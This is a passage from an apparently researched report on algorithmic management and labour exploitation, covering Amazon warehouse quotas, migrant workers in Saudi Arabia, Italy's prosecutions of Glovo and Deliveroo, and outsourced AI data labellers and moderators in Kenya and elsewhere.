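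Amazon says that its economists found Soteria's method flawed and that the company never used the study. A second internal team suggested that workers' "frailty" explained the injuries. Project Soteria came up in a Washington state case in which the safety regulator accused Amazon of setting a hazardous pace. In July 2024, after six weeks of testimony, a judge ruled that the regulator had not proved its claim. Amazon says that the ruling survived an appeal. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reported in December 2024 that regulators were still challenging it. The ruling counts against treating Soteria as settled science, but it does not establish that the pace was safe.

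A second study, Project Elderwand, found that a picker's risk of lower-back injury rises after 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. That is about 216 movements an hour if the shift includes an hour's break. If each item counts as one movement, a picker who kept up the 350 items an hour that several workers reported would reach 1,940 movements after about five and a half hours.

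Amazon never adopted the limit. It describes Elderwand as a trial of forced breaks that did not help. That may be true of the breaks, but it does not address the separate finding about how many repetitions a worker's back can withstand.

### State laws on warehouse quotas

Several US states have responded by regulating the quotas. The first of these laws, California's, took effect in 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of any quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty for missing it. A worker who believes a quota kept them from taking a break or violated a safety rule can ask for the quota and 90 days of their own speed data.

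The law also bars quotas that stop people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety rules. An employer cannot punish a worker for missing such a quota or one it never disclosed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws. Minnesota's definition of a quota also covers standards that divide a worker's day into time on task and time off task, so it includes idle-time records as well as hourly rates.

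In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, or $100 for each. The state said that the company had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and assessed workers against their colleagues. Under California's definition, a quota exists when a worker must perform at a specified speed, or complete a set amount of work in a given time, and may be punished for failing. If Amazon's argument succeeded, an employer could avoid the law by comparing workers with each other instead of setting a fixed target.

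New York went beyond disclosure in June 2025, when a further law began requiring large warehouse employers to assess the risk of strain injuries and act to reduce it. The law lets the state examine the pace of work even where a company says it has no quota.

Congress has considered a national version. *Senator Markey Statement on Senate HELP Committee Report on Working Conditions* (2024), from the senator's office, describes the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which he introduced in May 2024 and again, with bipartisan support, that September. The bill would have required employers to disclose quotas, banned dangerous quotas, and required the federal safety agency to write a standard on strain injuries. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

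### Migrant workers in Saudi Arabia

Laws like these rely on workers being able to complain or quit when they learn that a quota is unlawful. Amnesty International's 2023 report on Amazon's warehouses in Saudi Arabia describes workers who could not safely do either. Amnesty interviewed 22 Nepali men who had worked in the warehouses, employed by Saudi labour supply companies rather than Amazon.

Recruiters in Nepal had charged the men an average of about $1,500 each, and many had borrowed the money at high interest. Some had believed that Amazon would employ them directly and learned only shortly before they flew that it would not. In the warehouses they worked to performance targets under close monitoring, with little rest. When the work ended, some supply companies left men in crowded housing without pay and withheld the papers they needed to change jobs. Other companies demanded money before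 they would let the men go home. Amnesty concluded that some of the men had probably been trafficked for labour exploitation.

The targets were the part of the job most like work in an American warehouse, but losing the job could do more harm. A man who owes $1,500 and can save $150 a month has to keep the job for ten months to repay the loan, and longer with interest. A supervisor who threatens to send him away after two months is threatening to leave him with a debt he may never be able to repay from wages in Nepal. A packer in Missouri who faces the same threat could lose the job and perhaps go some weeks without pay, which can be serious, but would be free to look for another employer.

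Debt makes it harder for workers to refuse a target, but the barriers to leaving bring these cases closest to forced labour. The men's accounts match several of the ILO's indicators of forced labour, including deception, withheld wages and abuse of vulnerability.

Amazon controlled the pace of work, while the recruiters and supply companies controlled the debt, the housing and the exit papers, which made the coercion hard to see from inside a warehouse. Scanner records could show how fast a man picked, but not what he had paid for the job. To find that out, Amazon would have had to check the recruiters' charges and the supply companies' contracts, or ask the men in a setting where they could answer safely.

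After the abuses came to light, Amazon said that an outside consultant had found recruitment fees, poor housing and other breaches of its supply chain standards. In February 2024 it announced that more than 700 workers had received $1.9 million in reimbursed fees, or roughly $2,700 each. Amnesty's 22 interviews could not show how common the fees were, but the scale of the repayments indicates that they were widespread among contracted workers.

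## Delivery apps in Italy's labour-exploitation cases

Milan prosecutors accuse the companies behind Glovo and Deliveroo of labour exploitation, a crime that can bring six years in prison and that Italian law separates from forced labour. In 2026 a judge confirmed court supervision of both companies. The cases are mainly about pay, which the apps' software calculates. Couriers can still leave far more easily than the Nepali packers in Saudi Arabia, because they choose when to work and can close the app halfway through an evening.

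### From an order to a fee

Much of what outsiders know about these apps comes from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Its inspectors examined the systems of Deliveroo and Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, in 2019, and returned to Foodinho in 2022 and 2023. The authority's decisions draw on what the inspectors saw on screen and what the companies told them.

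According to the Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), riders booked one-hour slots in advance and confirmed in the app when each slot began. When a customer ordered, software run by Glovo's Spanish parent company generally offered the job to the rider nearest the restaurant. The offer showed an approximate fee, but the rider learned the exact pick-up address only after accepting and the customer's address only after collecting the food. By 2022, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), the software used five inputs: the rider's vehicle and position, the distance to the restaurant, the distance from there to the customer, and the phone's battery level.

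The fee in 2019 combined a base amount that varied by city, a rate per kilometre, and 5 cents for each minute of waiting at the restaurant after the first 10 to 15. A half-hour wait therefore earned a rider between 75 cents and €1. The formula included nothing for the time between orders, though Foodinho sometimes added a bonus, for example when it rained.

Deliveroo's app gave riders 60 seconds to accept an order before passing it to someone else, according to the Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). The company said that refusing an order did not lower a rider's standing, although the system recorded the refusal and the rider lost the fee.

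### Scores and shifts

Foodinho's riders needed to book slots to work, and the company let those with higher "excellence scores" book first. In 2023 the score covered the previous 28 days of use and had four parts, weighted differently in each city. In Florence, the number of orders delivered made up 45%, customer ratings 33%, work in high-demand slots 17%, and turning up for booked slots 5%.

The software then rescaled each part of the score so that the lowest-scoring rider in the city got 0 and the highest got 5. If scores ran from 4 to 5, a rider on 4.5 would end up with 2.5. As with Amazon's expected rates, a rider who did the same work as last month could get a lower score because others did more.

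High-demand slots came to six hours a week, usually on Saturday and Sunday evenings. A Florence rider who never worked them but had top marks in everything else would have scored 4.15 out of 5 before the final adjustment. The weights could also make a low score hard to raise, since a rider who gets fewer slots delivers fewer orders, and orders count most towards the score.

Foodinho maintained that riders booked freely. The Garante checked the booking data and found that some slots in Rome and Milan filled up every day, so riders with low scores could not get them. It concluded that the score increased or reduced riders' chances of getting work.

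In 2019, Deliveroo opened shift bookings on Mondays at 11am, 3pm and 5pm, with earlier times for riders who had worked Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings and had not missed shifts they had booked. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that the booking system discriminated against riders because it marked down everyone who missed a shift, including those on strike (Nardocci, 2021).

### Tracking and blocked accounts

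Foodinho's map updated riders' positions about every 15 seconds, and Deliveroo recorded them every 12 seconds. Foodinho said it located riders only during their slots, but the Garante found that the company's app kept collecting positions in the background and, until August 2023, even when the rider had not opened it. QuotidianoPiù (2024) reports that the app also passed location data to other companies outside working hours.

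Foodinho's system automatically blocked riders who held too much cash from customers, let a document expire, missed a medical check or training, or reached €5,000 in earnings. Foodinho deactivated accounts, usually permanently, when it suspected misuse, such as an account active in two cities at once. It emailed the rider, who had six days to reply while the account was suspended.

In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked accounts 53,861 times. About 36,500 riders made at least one delivery that year, so there were roughly three blocks for every two active riders, though some riders were probably blocked several times. Some blocks were undeserved because the app sometimes crashed while riders were taking a selfie to prove their identity, and the system counted the crash as a failed check.

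Such errors raise f, the risk that someone who complied is punished, unless staff correct them. Foodinho argued that its staff played a real part in decisions, and its expert had counted 198 manual changes to scores and slots across Italy in one week. The Garante thought that was far too few for a workforce of thousands, and added that none of the changes showed a person deciding the original score. Riders could object to a bad rating but could not see which customer or order it came from.

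The second investigation began after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. An employee disabled the rider's account, and the system automatically sent the standard deactivation message. Foodinho called this a human error and said it had closed the account so that nobody else could use it.

The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho was still contesting its fine in court in late 2023, and the Garante fined it another €5 million in 2024. The breaches included poor information for riders, excessive data collection and a lack of safeguards for automated decisions.

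Most of the software that the Garante described follows fixed rules. The score is a weighted average, and a block depends on a threshold or an expiry date. The identity check is AI because it uses face recognition. Losing a slot has the same effect on a rider whether or not AI caused it, so the Garante applied the rules on automated decisions without needing to decide whether the system was AI.

### The crime of labour exploitation

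*Caporalato* is the Italian word for the gangmaster system, in which a *caporale* recruits farm workers by the day, drives them to the fields and takes part of their pay. Parliament made it a crime in 2011 by adding article 603-bis to the criminal code. The first version covered only intermediaries who used violence, threats or intimidation. A reform in 2016 extended it to employers and removed coercion from the basic offence, which now has two elements:

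- the employer subjects workers to exploitative conditions;
- the employer takes advantage of their "state of need".

Any one of four kinds of evidence can indicate exploitation: repeated pay that is clearly out of line with the collective agreements of the most representative unions, or out of proportion to the work; repeated breaches of the rules on hours and rest; a breach of safety rules; or degrading working conditions, surveillance or housing. Degrading surveillance can therefore be an indicator by itself, unlike in the ILO's indicators of forced labour.

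The basic offence carries one to six years in prison, or five to eight if it involves violence or threats. Italy's highest court has held that a worker is in a state of need when serious difficulty, even temporary, leads them to accept very bad terms, even if they have not lost all freedom of choice.

Prosecutors have pursued labour exploitation well beyond farming. *Caporalato e sfruttamento del lavoro nelle filiere* (Alvino and Razzolini, 2026) collects academic work on exploitation in supply chains that draws on the Milan prosecutors' investigations.

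### Uber Eats

The first app case resembled traditional gangmastering. In May 2020 a Milan court put Uber's Italian company under judicial administration. Intermediary firms had recruited riders for Uber Eats, many of them asylum seekers, paid them about €3 a delivery whatever the distance or weather, and docked their pay for refusing orders. The court ended the administration in March 2021.

A judge sentenced a manager of one of the intermediaries to three years and eight months in prison and ordered €440,000 in compensation. *Caporalato su rider condanna a Milano* (2026) calls this the first conviction in the case. The news aggregator Zazoom published the item in June 2026, but the details match a 2021 verdict. The conviction is important because no one has been found guilty in the later cases against Glovo and Deliveroo.

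In February 2021 the labour inspectorate announced findings against Just Eat, Foodinho, Uber Eats and Deliveroo that covered 60,000 riders (Ispettorato Nazionale del Lavoro, *Assicurate tutele del lavoro subordinato per 60.000 riders*, 2021). Deliveroo went to court over a related demand for about €68 million in unpaid social security contributions. It argued that its riders were free and autonomous, but in 2023 a Milan labour court ordered it to pay contributions, according to Eurofound. The same year an appeal court in Turin ruled that Glovo riders were employees.

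### The 2026 orders

Glovo and Deliveroo deal with riders directly, so the Milan prosecutor Paolo Storari accused the companies of exploitation rather than an intermediary gangmaster. In February 2026 he placed both under urgent judicial control. Under this measure, the business keeps running while a court-appointed administrator works alongside its managers and makes sure the company corrects unlawful practices.

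| | Foodinho (Glovo) | Deliveroo Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order | 9 February 2026 | 25 February 2026 |
| Riders affected, by prosecutors' estimate | 2,000 in Milan, 40,000 in Italy | 3,000 in Milan, 20,000 in Italy |
| Alleged pay per delivery | €2.50 on average | €3 to €5 |
| Largest alleged gap below the poverty line | 76.95% | 90% |

LaPresse (2026) reports that some Foodinho riders earned up to 81.62% less than the pay set by the sector's collective agreement, and that the company's sole director is under investigation. The evidence included testimony from 39 migrant workers, according to Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026). The 90% figure for Deliveroo comes from ETF's *Judicial supervision for Deliveroo and Glovo* (2026), a statement by Europe's transport unions.

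These maximum gaps are a weak guide to what most riders earn. Someone who rides two evenings a week will fall far below a monthly poverty line even at a good hourly rate. L'Indipendente's *Caporalato e sfruttamento* (2026) gives more useful figures from the prosecutors' sample of Foodinho riders, in which 75% were below the poverty line, by an average of about €5,000 a year. The total of 40,000 riders is the whole workforce, and no court has found that each of them was exploited.

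The algorithm sets the fee for each delivery, so if pay is unlawfully low, the company has to change the software. The algorithm is also relevant to whether riders are employees, because a company that scores and tracks people and assigns their shifts looks more like an employer than a client. Prosecutors in the case maintain that the riders should have employment contracts.

On 19 February Judge Roberto Crepaldi confirmed the control of Foodinho. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Gip validates commissioner of Glovo* reports that the company must introduce an algorithm that guarantees riders "an income compatible with constitutional dictates" and recalculate what it has paid so far. Article 36 of the Italian constitution entitles workers to pay sufficient for a free and dignified existence. Crepaldi later confirmed the control of Deliveroo, and Il Sole 24 Ore reported that its riders earned about €1,000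 a month.

According to Eurofound's *Milan Tribunal* (2026), the Deliveroo decision requires fair pay for riders whatever their employment status. The companies could not meet this requirement just by citing their existing collective agreement. Their trade association had signed that agreement in 2020 with one union, UGL, setting a minimum of €10 per hour of estimated delivery time. The larger union confederations rejected it.

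### Where the two cases stand

Glovo said in February that, contrary to some media reports, neither the court nor the prosecutors had ordered it to hire 40,000 riders. In June Foodinho asked the judge to lift the judicial control. Prosecutors opposed the request. Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) reports that they believed pay had risen only on paper, because riders still got nothing for about 30% of their activity. They also told the judge that Foodinho's plan would let it keep underpaying riders, according to Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026).

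The prosecutors also asked the judge to require employment contracts. The judge refused on 21 September because employment status is a matter for a labour court, according to Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l'istanza del pm* (2026). Two days later, Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026) reported that the prosecutors had appealed the refusal to Milan's review court.

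Deliveroo has come closer to an agreement. In August it promised to raise its hourly minimum from €10 to €14, provide protective equipment and limit riders' working time. Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026) reports that Storari gave a favourable opinion. ANSA's *Deliveroo ups riders' pay, limits work time* (2026) describes the promises as an attempt to get out of judicial supervision.

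The new minimum applies to estimated active time, so riders' pay still depends on the software's estimate. If a rider spends 30% of a shift waiting for orders, €14 an hour comes to €9.80 for each hour logged on, up from €7. Prosecutors had objected to unpaid time at Foodinho, so it is unclear why they accepted this formula from Deliveroo. The limits on hours and the safety measures may partly explain the difference.

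In May 2026 the competition authority (AGCM) inspected both companies' offices in a separate consumer-protection investigation. It suspects that their public claims about ethics did not match how they treated riders or how their algorithms worked (AGCM, 2026). In the criminal cases, judges have so far ruled on supervision and not on guilt.

### Can riders really log off?

A rider who is tired or disgusted with the pay can stop working. Foodinho told the Garante that it never deactivated an account because a rider refused work, and riders could cancel a slot without penalty until a minute before it began. Riders who stop usually face nothing worse than a lower score and worse slots. Losing the next job offer does not fit the "menace of any penalty" in Convention No. 29 well, especially if the rider can sign up with a rival app.

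Low pay limits riders' freedom to choose when they work. At €2.50 a delivery and two deliveries an hour, a rider needs 200 hours to earn €1,000 in a month, or about 46 hours a week. Someone who depends on that money for rent cannot take many evenings off. *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that workers deserve protection from poverty wages even if they choose when to log on. Its examples include couriers in Gulf countries who rode in extreme heat because they felt unable to refuse orders. Italian authorities investigated a platform in July 2025 for offering bonuses to riders who worked in high temperatures.

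The evidence against Glovo and Deliveroo shows that many riders have poor alternatives (a low u in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model), which lets a company pay them very little. It does not show that the companies added a penalty for leaving (g), and forced labour requires something of that kind.

Riders are most likely to face the threat of a penalty when they work on a rented account. Eurofound reports that investigators in 2022 and 2023 uncovered "digital *caporalato*", a trade in accounts that often relied on false documents. A migrant without the right papers cannot register, so someone else registers and rents out the login. The app pays the account holder, who decides how much to pass on and can lock the rider out by changing the password. The holder can also threaten to report the rider to the immigration authorities, which the ILO lists as an example of the menace of a penalty.

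Foodinho said its selfie checks were a defence against account renting and came out of talks on preventing *caporalato*. The checks may deter renting, but they could also make renters depend on having the account holder nearby to pass them. The Garante accepted that exploitation was a real problem, but judged the face recognition unlawful and told Foodinho to stop using it. Foodinho's simpler checks still look for one account being used in two places at once.

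A rented account is not necessarily a case of forced labour. Some account holders may be relatives or friends who take nothing from the rider. Investigators would have to find out who receives the money, what the rider owes, and what happens when the rider wants to stop, none of which the platform's delivery records show.

### Why prosecutors charged exploitation

The headline of Monaci's *Glovo under investigation for forced labour*, the English version of an Italian newspaper's report, is misleading because the accusation is *caporalato* under article 603-bis. Italy prosecutes the most serious coercion under article 600, on slavery and servitude, which carries eight to twenty years in prison. That offence requires keeping a person in continuous subjection and forcing them to work, which does not describe riders who can switch off the app and work for a competitor.

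Article 603-bis also suits the available evidence. Prosecutors can use payment records to compare the earnings of thousands of riders with a poverty line or a collective agreement, whereas proof of a threat usually has to come from individual workers, who may be afraid to speak. A state of need is harder to prove than low pay. Testimony from 39 migrants can show it for them and suggest it for others in the same position, but a student who delivers pizzas at weekends may not be in need at all.

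The offence can cover abusive pay even when a worker has agreed to it, and judicial control lets a court intervene before trial. This leaves open whether riders are employees, a question that the EU's Platform Work Directive and the ILO's negotiations on platform work also address. If the review court sides with the prosecutors, a criminal judge could make Foodinho hire its riders. Otherwise, the riders will have to establish their employment status in the labour courts.

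## Workers who label data for AI companies

AI models learn partly from examples that people prepare. Workers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech, rank a chatbot's answers, and label text as violent or harmless. Content moderators do closely related work when they decide whether a post breaks a social network's rules. AI developers buy this labour, usually through another company, whereas in the scam compounds their models ended up in software that criminals used. At least one developer, Meta, has also supplied software that measures the labour.

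### From developer to worker

Almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, according to SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational corporations. SOMO researcher Silva found in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of these intermediaries between them. Some are outsourcing firms, which employ staff and sell their labour to a client. Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi, did this for Meta. Others are platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, which treat workers as independent contractors and pay them by the task.

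*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes long chains of contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. A worker with a complaint may then be dealing with a firm that has no office. Amazon's cloud customers can order computing power together with human reviewers from vendors that Amazon recommends. SOMO found no sign that such services screen the vendors for working conditions or tell customers about those conditions.

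An AI developer may know a good deal about data workers it does not employ. Grace, a Kenyan whose name Arends changed, worked nights at Sama training Meta's AI products, including its smart glasses. She said that Sama recorded her attendance with a program called Zoho, while Meta's own system logged everything from her toilet breaks to her output.

### Queues, timers and scores

The fullest list of management tools comes from a study published in February 2026 by GIZ, Germany's development agency, with the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation. The study drew on more than 35 expert interviews, three group consultations and earlier research. It focused on sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and its participants included workers, labour organisers, researchers and journalists.

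Many workers receive tasks from a queue that sends a new one when they submit the last. One interviewee described a limit of 50 seconds per task, which would mean 576 tasks in an eight-hour shift without a break. Another said that moderators could not skip any item, however disturbing. Software scores speed and accuracy, and workers with low scores can lose a bonus or their job. One participant knew of workers who were not allowed any mistakes.

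Some companies watch workers through their webcams and track their mouse movements and keystrokes. One interviewee described being monitored this way for two years while working from home. Platforms may penalise people who cover the camera, or who disguise their location to get better opportunities. Platforms can also close an account without giving a clear reason or a chance to appeal, and they sometimes leave a country at short notice.

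A client can directly empty workers' task queues, which has much the same effect as dismissing them. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported on intimate recordings that Meta's glasses had captured. Grace said Meta cleared all of Sama's queues around midnight that day.

The GIZ study shows what tools exist but not how common they are, because its interviewees were not a sample of the workforce and it seldom identifies their employers. It also found that in some firms people rather than software still assign tasks and lead teams, and one worker under strain had been able to discuss a lighter load with a supervisor. Another interviewee had heard of a moderation team that was replacing supervisors with automation, which would make such requests impossible.

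Software can score a worker's accuracy by comparing answers with ones already known to be right, which need not involve AI, or by having a trained model judge them. *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), by the Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch, uses testimony gathered through worker groups on Telegram and WhatsApp. Vivian, a former moderator, said that even minor disagreements with the automated quality check could affect bonuses, shifts and job security.

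Aman, a moderator from Ethiopia's Tigray region, had to judge posts about the war there quickly. Many were ambiguous, and poor scores on them reduced his bonus. Wrongful penalties like this (f in the earlier inequality) are bound to be common when workers are scored as if disputed questions had one right answer.

Several of these Kenyan workers had also spent months "on the bench", suspended without pay but expected to remain available. This makes it hard to take another job, and non-compete clauses make it harder. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, both practices lower u, the value of a worker's alternatives.

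### A survey of American data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

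Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay earns about $11.76 an hour overall. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% regularly received tasks they had not been properly trained for.

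AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that American conditions resemble those in poorer countries. Unpaid waiting and time limits are very similar, but pay is much less so. Grace earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230, or roughly $1.40 an hour for 20 eight-hour shifts, although prices in Nairobi are lower. The survey is small, and a union that wants to organise these workers helped to run it, so the percentages may not hold for all American data workers.

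### Posada's research in Venezuela

Venezuela became a centre of data work during its economic collapse. Julián Posada, a sociologist now at Yale, told Hendrix that a colleague had noticed unexplained traffic from the country to data-work sites (*Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, 2026). Posada planned fieldwork there, but the pandemic forced him to do the research online from 2020.

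Posada (2021), in *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America*, combined web traffic for 93 platforms, interviews with Venezuelans who worked for four of them, and the platforms' documents. The clients were in rich countries and the workers in poorer ones, and how platforms organised tasks limited what workers could decide. The traffic data show where visitors came from but not how much they worked or earned.

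In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied how clients' wishes reach workers. They analysed 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients at three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They found that people who depended on the income tended to obey the instructions, and that interfaces and performance metrics left them little room to interpret the data differently. The pressure the study describes comes mostly from workers' need for money, since someone with no other source of dollars can hardly afford a rejected task.

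Workers can also lose part of their pay before it reaches them. Posada's *Deeply embedded wages* (2024) traces how pay passes through a network of intermediaries in digital currencies. Each intermediary can take a commission, and the currency may lose value on the way. If a worker earns $20 and three intermediaries each keep 5% of what they receive, the worker gets $17.15. The platform has paid in full, so this is not withholding of wages in the ILO's sense, but the worker still receives less than the promised pay.

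Platforms can offer better terms. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro studied Remotasks Plus Venezuela, an experiment in which a subsidiary of Scale AI offered training and a minimum hourly wage. It ran only from March 2020 to April 2021. Payment by the task remains common. AFP (2025) reported that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, earned 5 to 25 US cents a task on five platforms.

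### The Kenyan lawsuits

In 2019 Sama recruited Daniel Motaung, a South African, to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Motaung claims that Sama's advertisements used titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a union, and in May 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta.

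Motaung's lawyers argue that the misleading advertisements amounted to forced labour, and that bringing disadvantaged workers to Nairobi under false pretences was trafficking. Sama calls the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing" and says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta says it never employed him.

A second case followed when Sama closed its moderation centre in January 2023. About 183 moderators challenged their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told Majorel, its next contractor, not to hire them. If true, this resembles the shared blacklist discussed earlier. Musambi (2024), in the Associated Press report *Kenya*, reported that the moderators were paid $414 a month and were seeking $1.6 billion.

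So far the courts have mostly ruled on whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. According to Nothias, a researcher at New York University, a judge held in 2023 that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts with Facebook's own software. As with the Italian delivery apps, the software that controls the work has become evidence of who the employer is. Mediation failed later in 2023. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead, and Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook* reports that a judge refused to halt the dismissal case while Meta turned to the Supreme Court.

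The employment court was due to rule on both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), leaving the claims of forced labour and trafficking undecided. Another 30 former moderators have since sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

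The dispute has also become political. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) found that Sama took its legal troubles to Kenya's president. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan technology rights group, called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

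These suits are about moderators. The people who labelled data for Meta's AI lost their jobs in April 2026, when Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. A Kenyan workers' organisation believes that Meta was punishing people for speaking out about its smart glasses. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* lists the British and Kenyan inquiries and the American lawsuit that followed, all of which concern privacy rather than the treatment of the workers.

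### Does the ILO's test apply?

Some of the ILO's indicators of forced labour do appear in this evidence, though several of them rest on allegations.

| Indicator | Evidence from data work and moderation |
|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | Platforms recruited in Venezuela during its collapse, and intermediaries in Nairobi's slums |
| Deception | Motaung's claim about misleading advertisements, which no court has decided |
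| Intimidation and threats | Workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines report retaliation for organising |
| Withholding of wages | Unpaid waiting, training and "bench" time, but little sign that employers hold back earned pay to stop people leaving |
| Isolation | Non-disclosure agreements and work alone at home, but nobody cuts workers off from other people |
| Abusive conditions and overtime | Repeated exposure to violent and sexual material, and days of 16 hours or more for some labellers |
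| Debt bondage | No reports of a debt that workers must pay off through the job |
| Confinement, violence, seized documents | No reports; platforms ask for identity details but do not keep workers' passports |

The reports of retaliation come from Equidem, a labour rights group, whose findings the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarises. In a policy brief based on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers, Equidem (2025) reported widespread "forced labour risks". The brief does not establish how widespread these risks are among labellers in particular, because it treats both groups together and some of the riders were in the Gulf, where debt and employer-controlled permits are common.

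Most data workers risk losing only their next task or their job if they stop, which hardly amounts to the menace of a penalty. A labeller in Medellín who closes her laptop loses income, which is serious because she is poor, but the platform does not punish her further. This is why researchers usually describe the work as exploitative rather than forced. Some labellers work 16 hours a day, but they do so because each job pays so little, not because an employer forces them to stay at their desks.

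Migrant moderators in Nairobi are the hardest cases. Nothias notes that many of them were left without work permits when Sama's centre closed, and dismissal could force them to leave Kenya. For someone from Tigray during the war, that could have meant returning to danger. If a manager had told such a person to keep reviewing violent videos or lose the right to stay, this could meet the ILO's test.

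In the dismissal case, the moderators mainly wanted the court to stop Sama from ending their jobs. That does not prove that they worked freely, because a migrant may stay in a damaging job to avoid deportation. A court would need to know whether anyone asked to leave or change tasks, and what managers said about permits in reply. Even if Sama misled Motaung, as he alleges, Motaung would also have to show that some penalty kept him there once he knew what the job was.

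### Pay standards and supplier codes

Large technology companies commonly have supplier codes that prohibit forced labour, but most of the problems described here fall short of that. The companies' promises about pay and health care would matter more to a labeller. Meta replied to Equidem that it takes support for reviewers seriously and requires its contractors to provide round-the-clock help on site.

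Sama had counsellors in its Nairobi office. Grace distrusted them because she had seen them at lunch with senior managers. She is one witness, but her account suggests that a contractor can meet a requirement to provide counsellors without giving workers help they are willing to use. An auditor who checked only that the counsellors existed would have missed the problem.

Sama says that its staff received living wages and full medical benefits. Its late founder, Leila Janah, had argued that paying much more than local rates would "distort local labor markets". Grace called her own pay "not really enough". For *Life After Meta* (2026), the WageIndicator foundation and the Data Labelers Association surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers. They found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and no women earned WageIndicator's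 "living tariff".

That tariff is higher than an ordinary living wage because it includes costs that self-employed workers have to cover, such as internet access and insurance. The survey also covered several employers and took place during the mass layoffs, so it does not directly test Sama's claim. It does suggest that many labellers are short of money even when they are paid the legal minimum, which limits what a supplier code can achieve if it requires only compliance with local law.

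There is little public evidence that developers enforce their standards, and outsiders have trouble checking. Big technology companies usually do not disclose which data-work firms they use, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating of developers' openness. The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss nonprofit PersonalData.IO have filled part of this gap by mapping the outsourcing of data work from 39 African countries to clients including Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. Due diligence laws could require developers to do this mapping.

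Meta's decision to end its contract with Sama is the clearest recent case of a developer acting on its standards. Meta said that Sama did not meet its requirements, but it did not publish an audit that would let others judge. More than 1,000 workers lost their jobs as a result. A developer that wanted to raise standards without causing such job losses could put a minimum rate and paid waiting time into its contracts, and give a supplier time to correct a breach before withdrawing the work.

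## Rules for algorithmic management at work

Most countries have no law specifically for software that manages employees. The European Union has gone furthest. Its privacy law covers nearly every workplace, but employers do not yet have to meet the main duties in its AI law, and most member states have not put its rules for platform workers into national law. The ILO adopted a treaty on platform work in June 2026, and in September California restricted automated dismissal. These rules depend on employers operating openly and workers being able to complain, so they would do little for people in a scam compound but matter more in warehouses, call centres and delivery apps.

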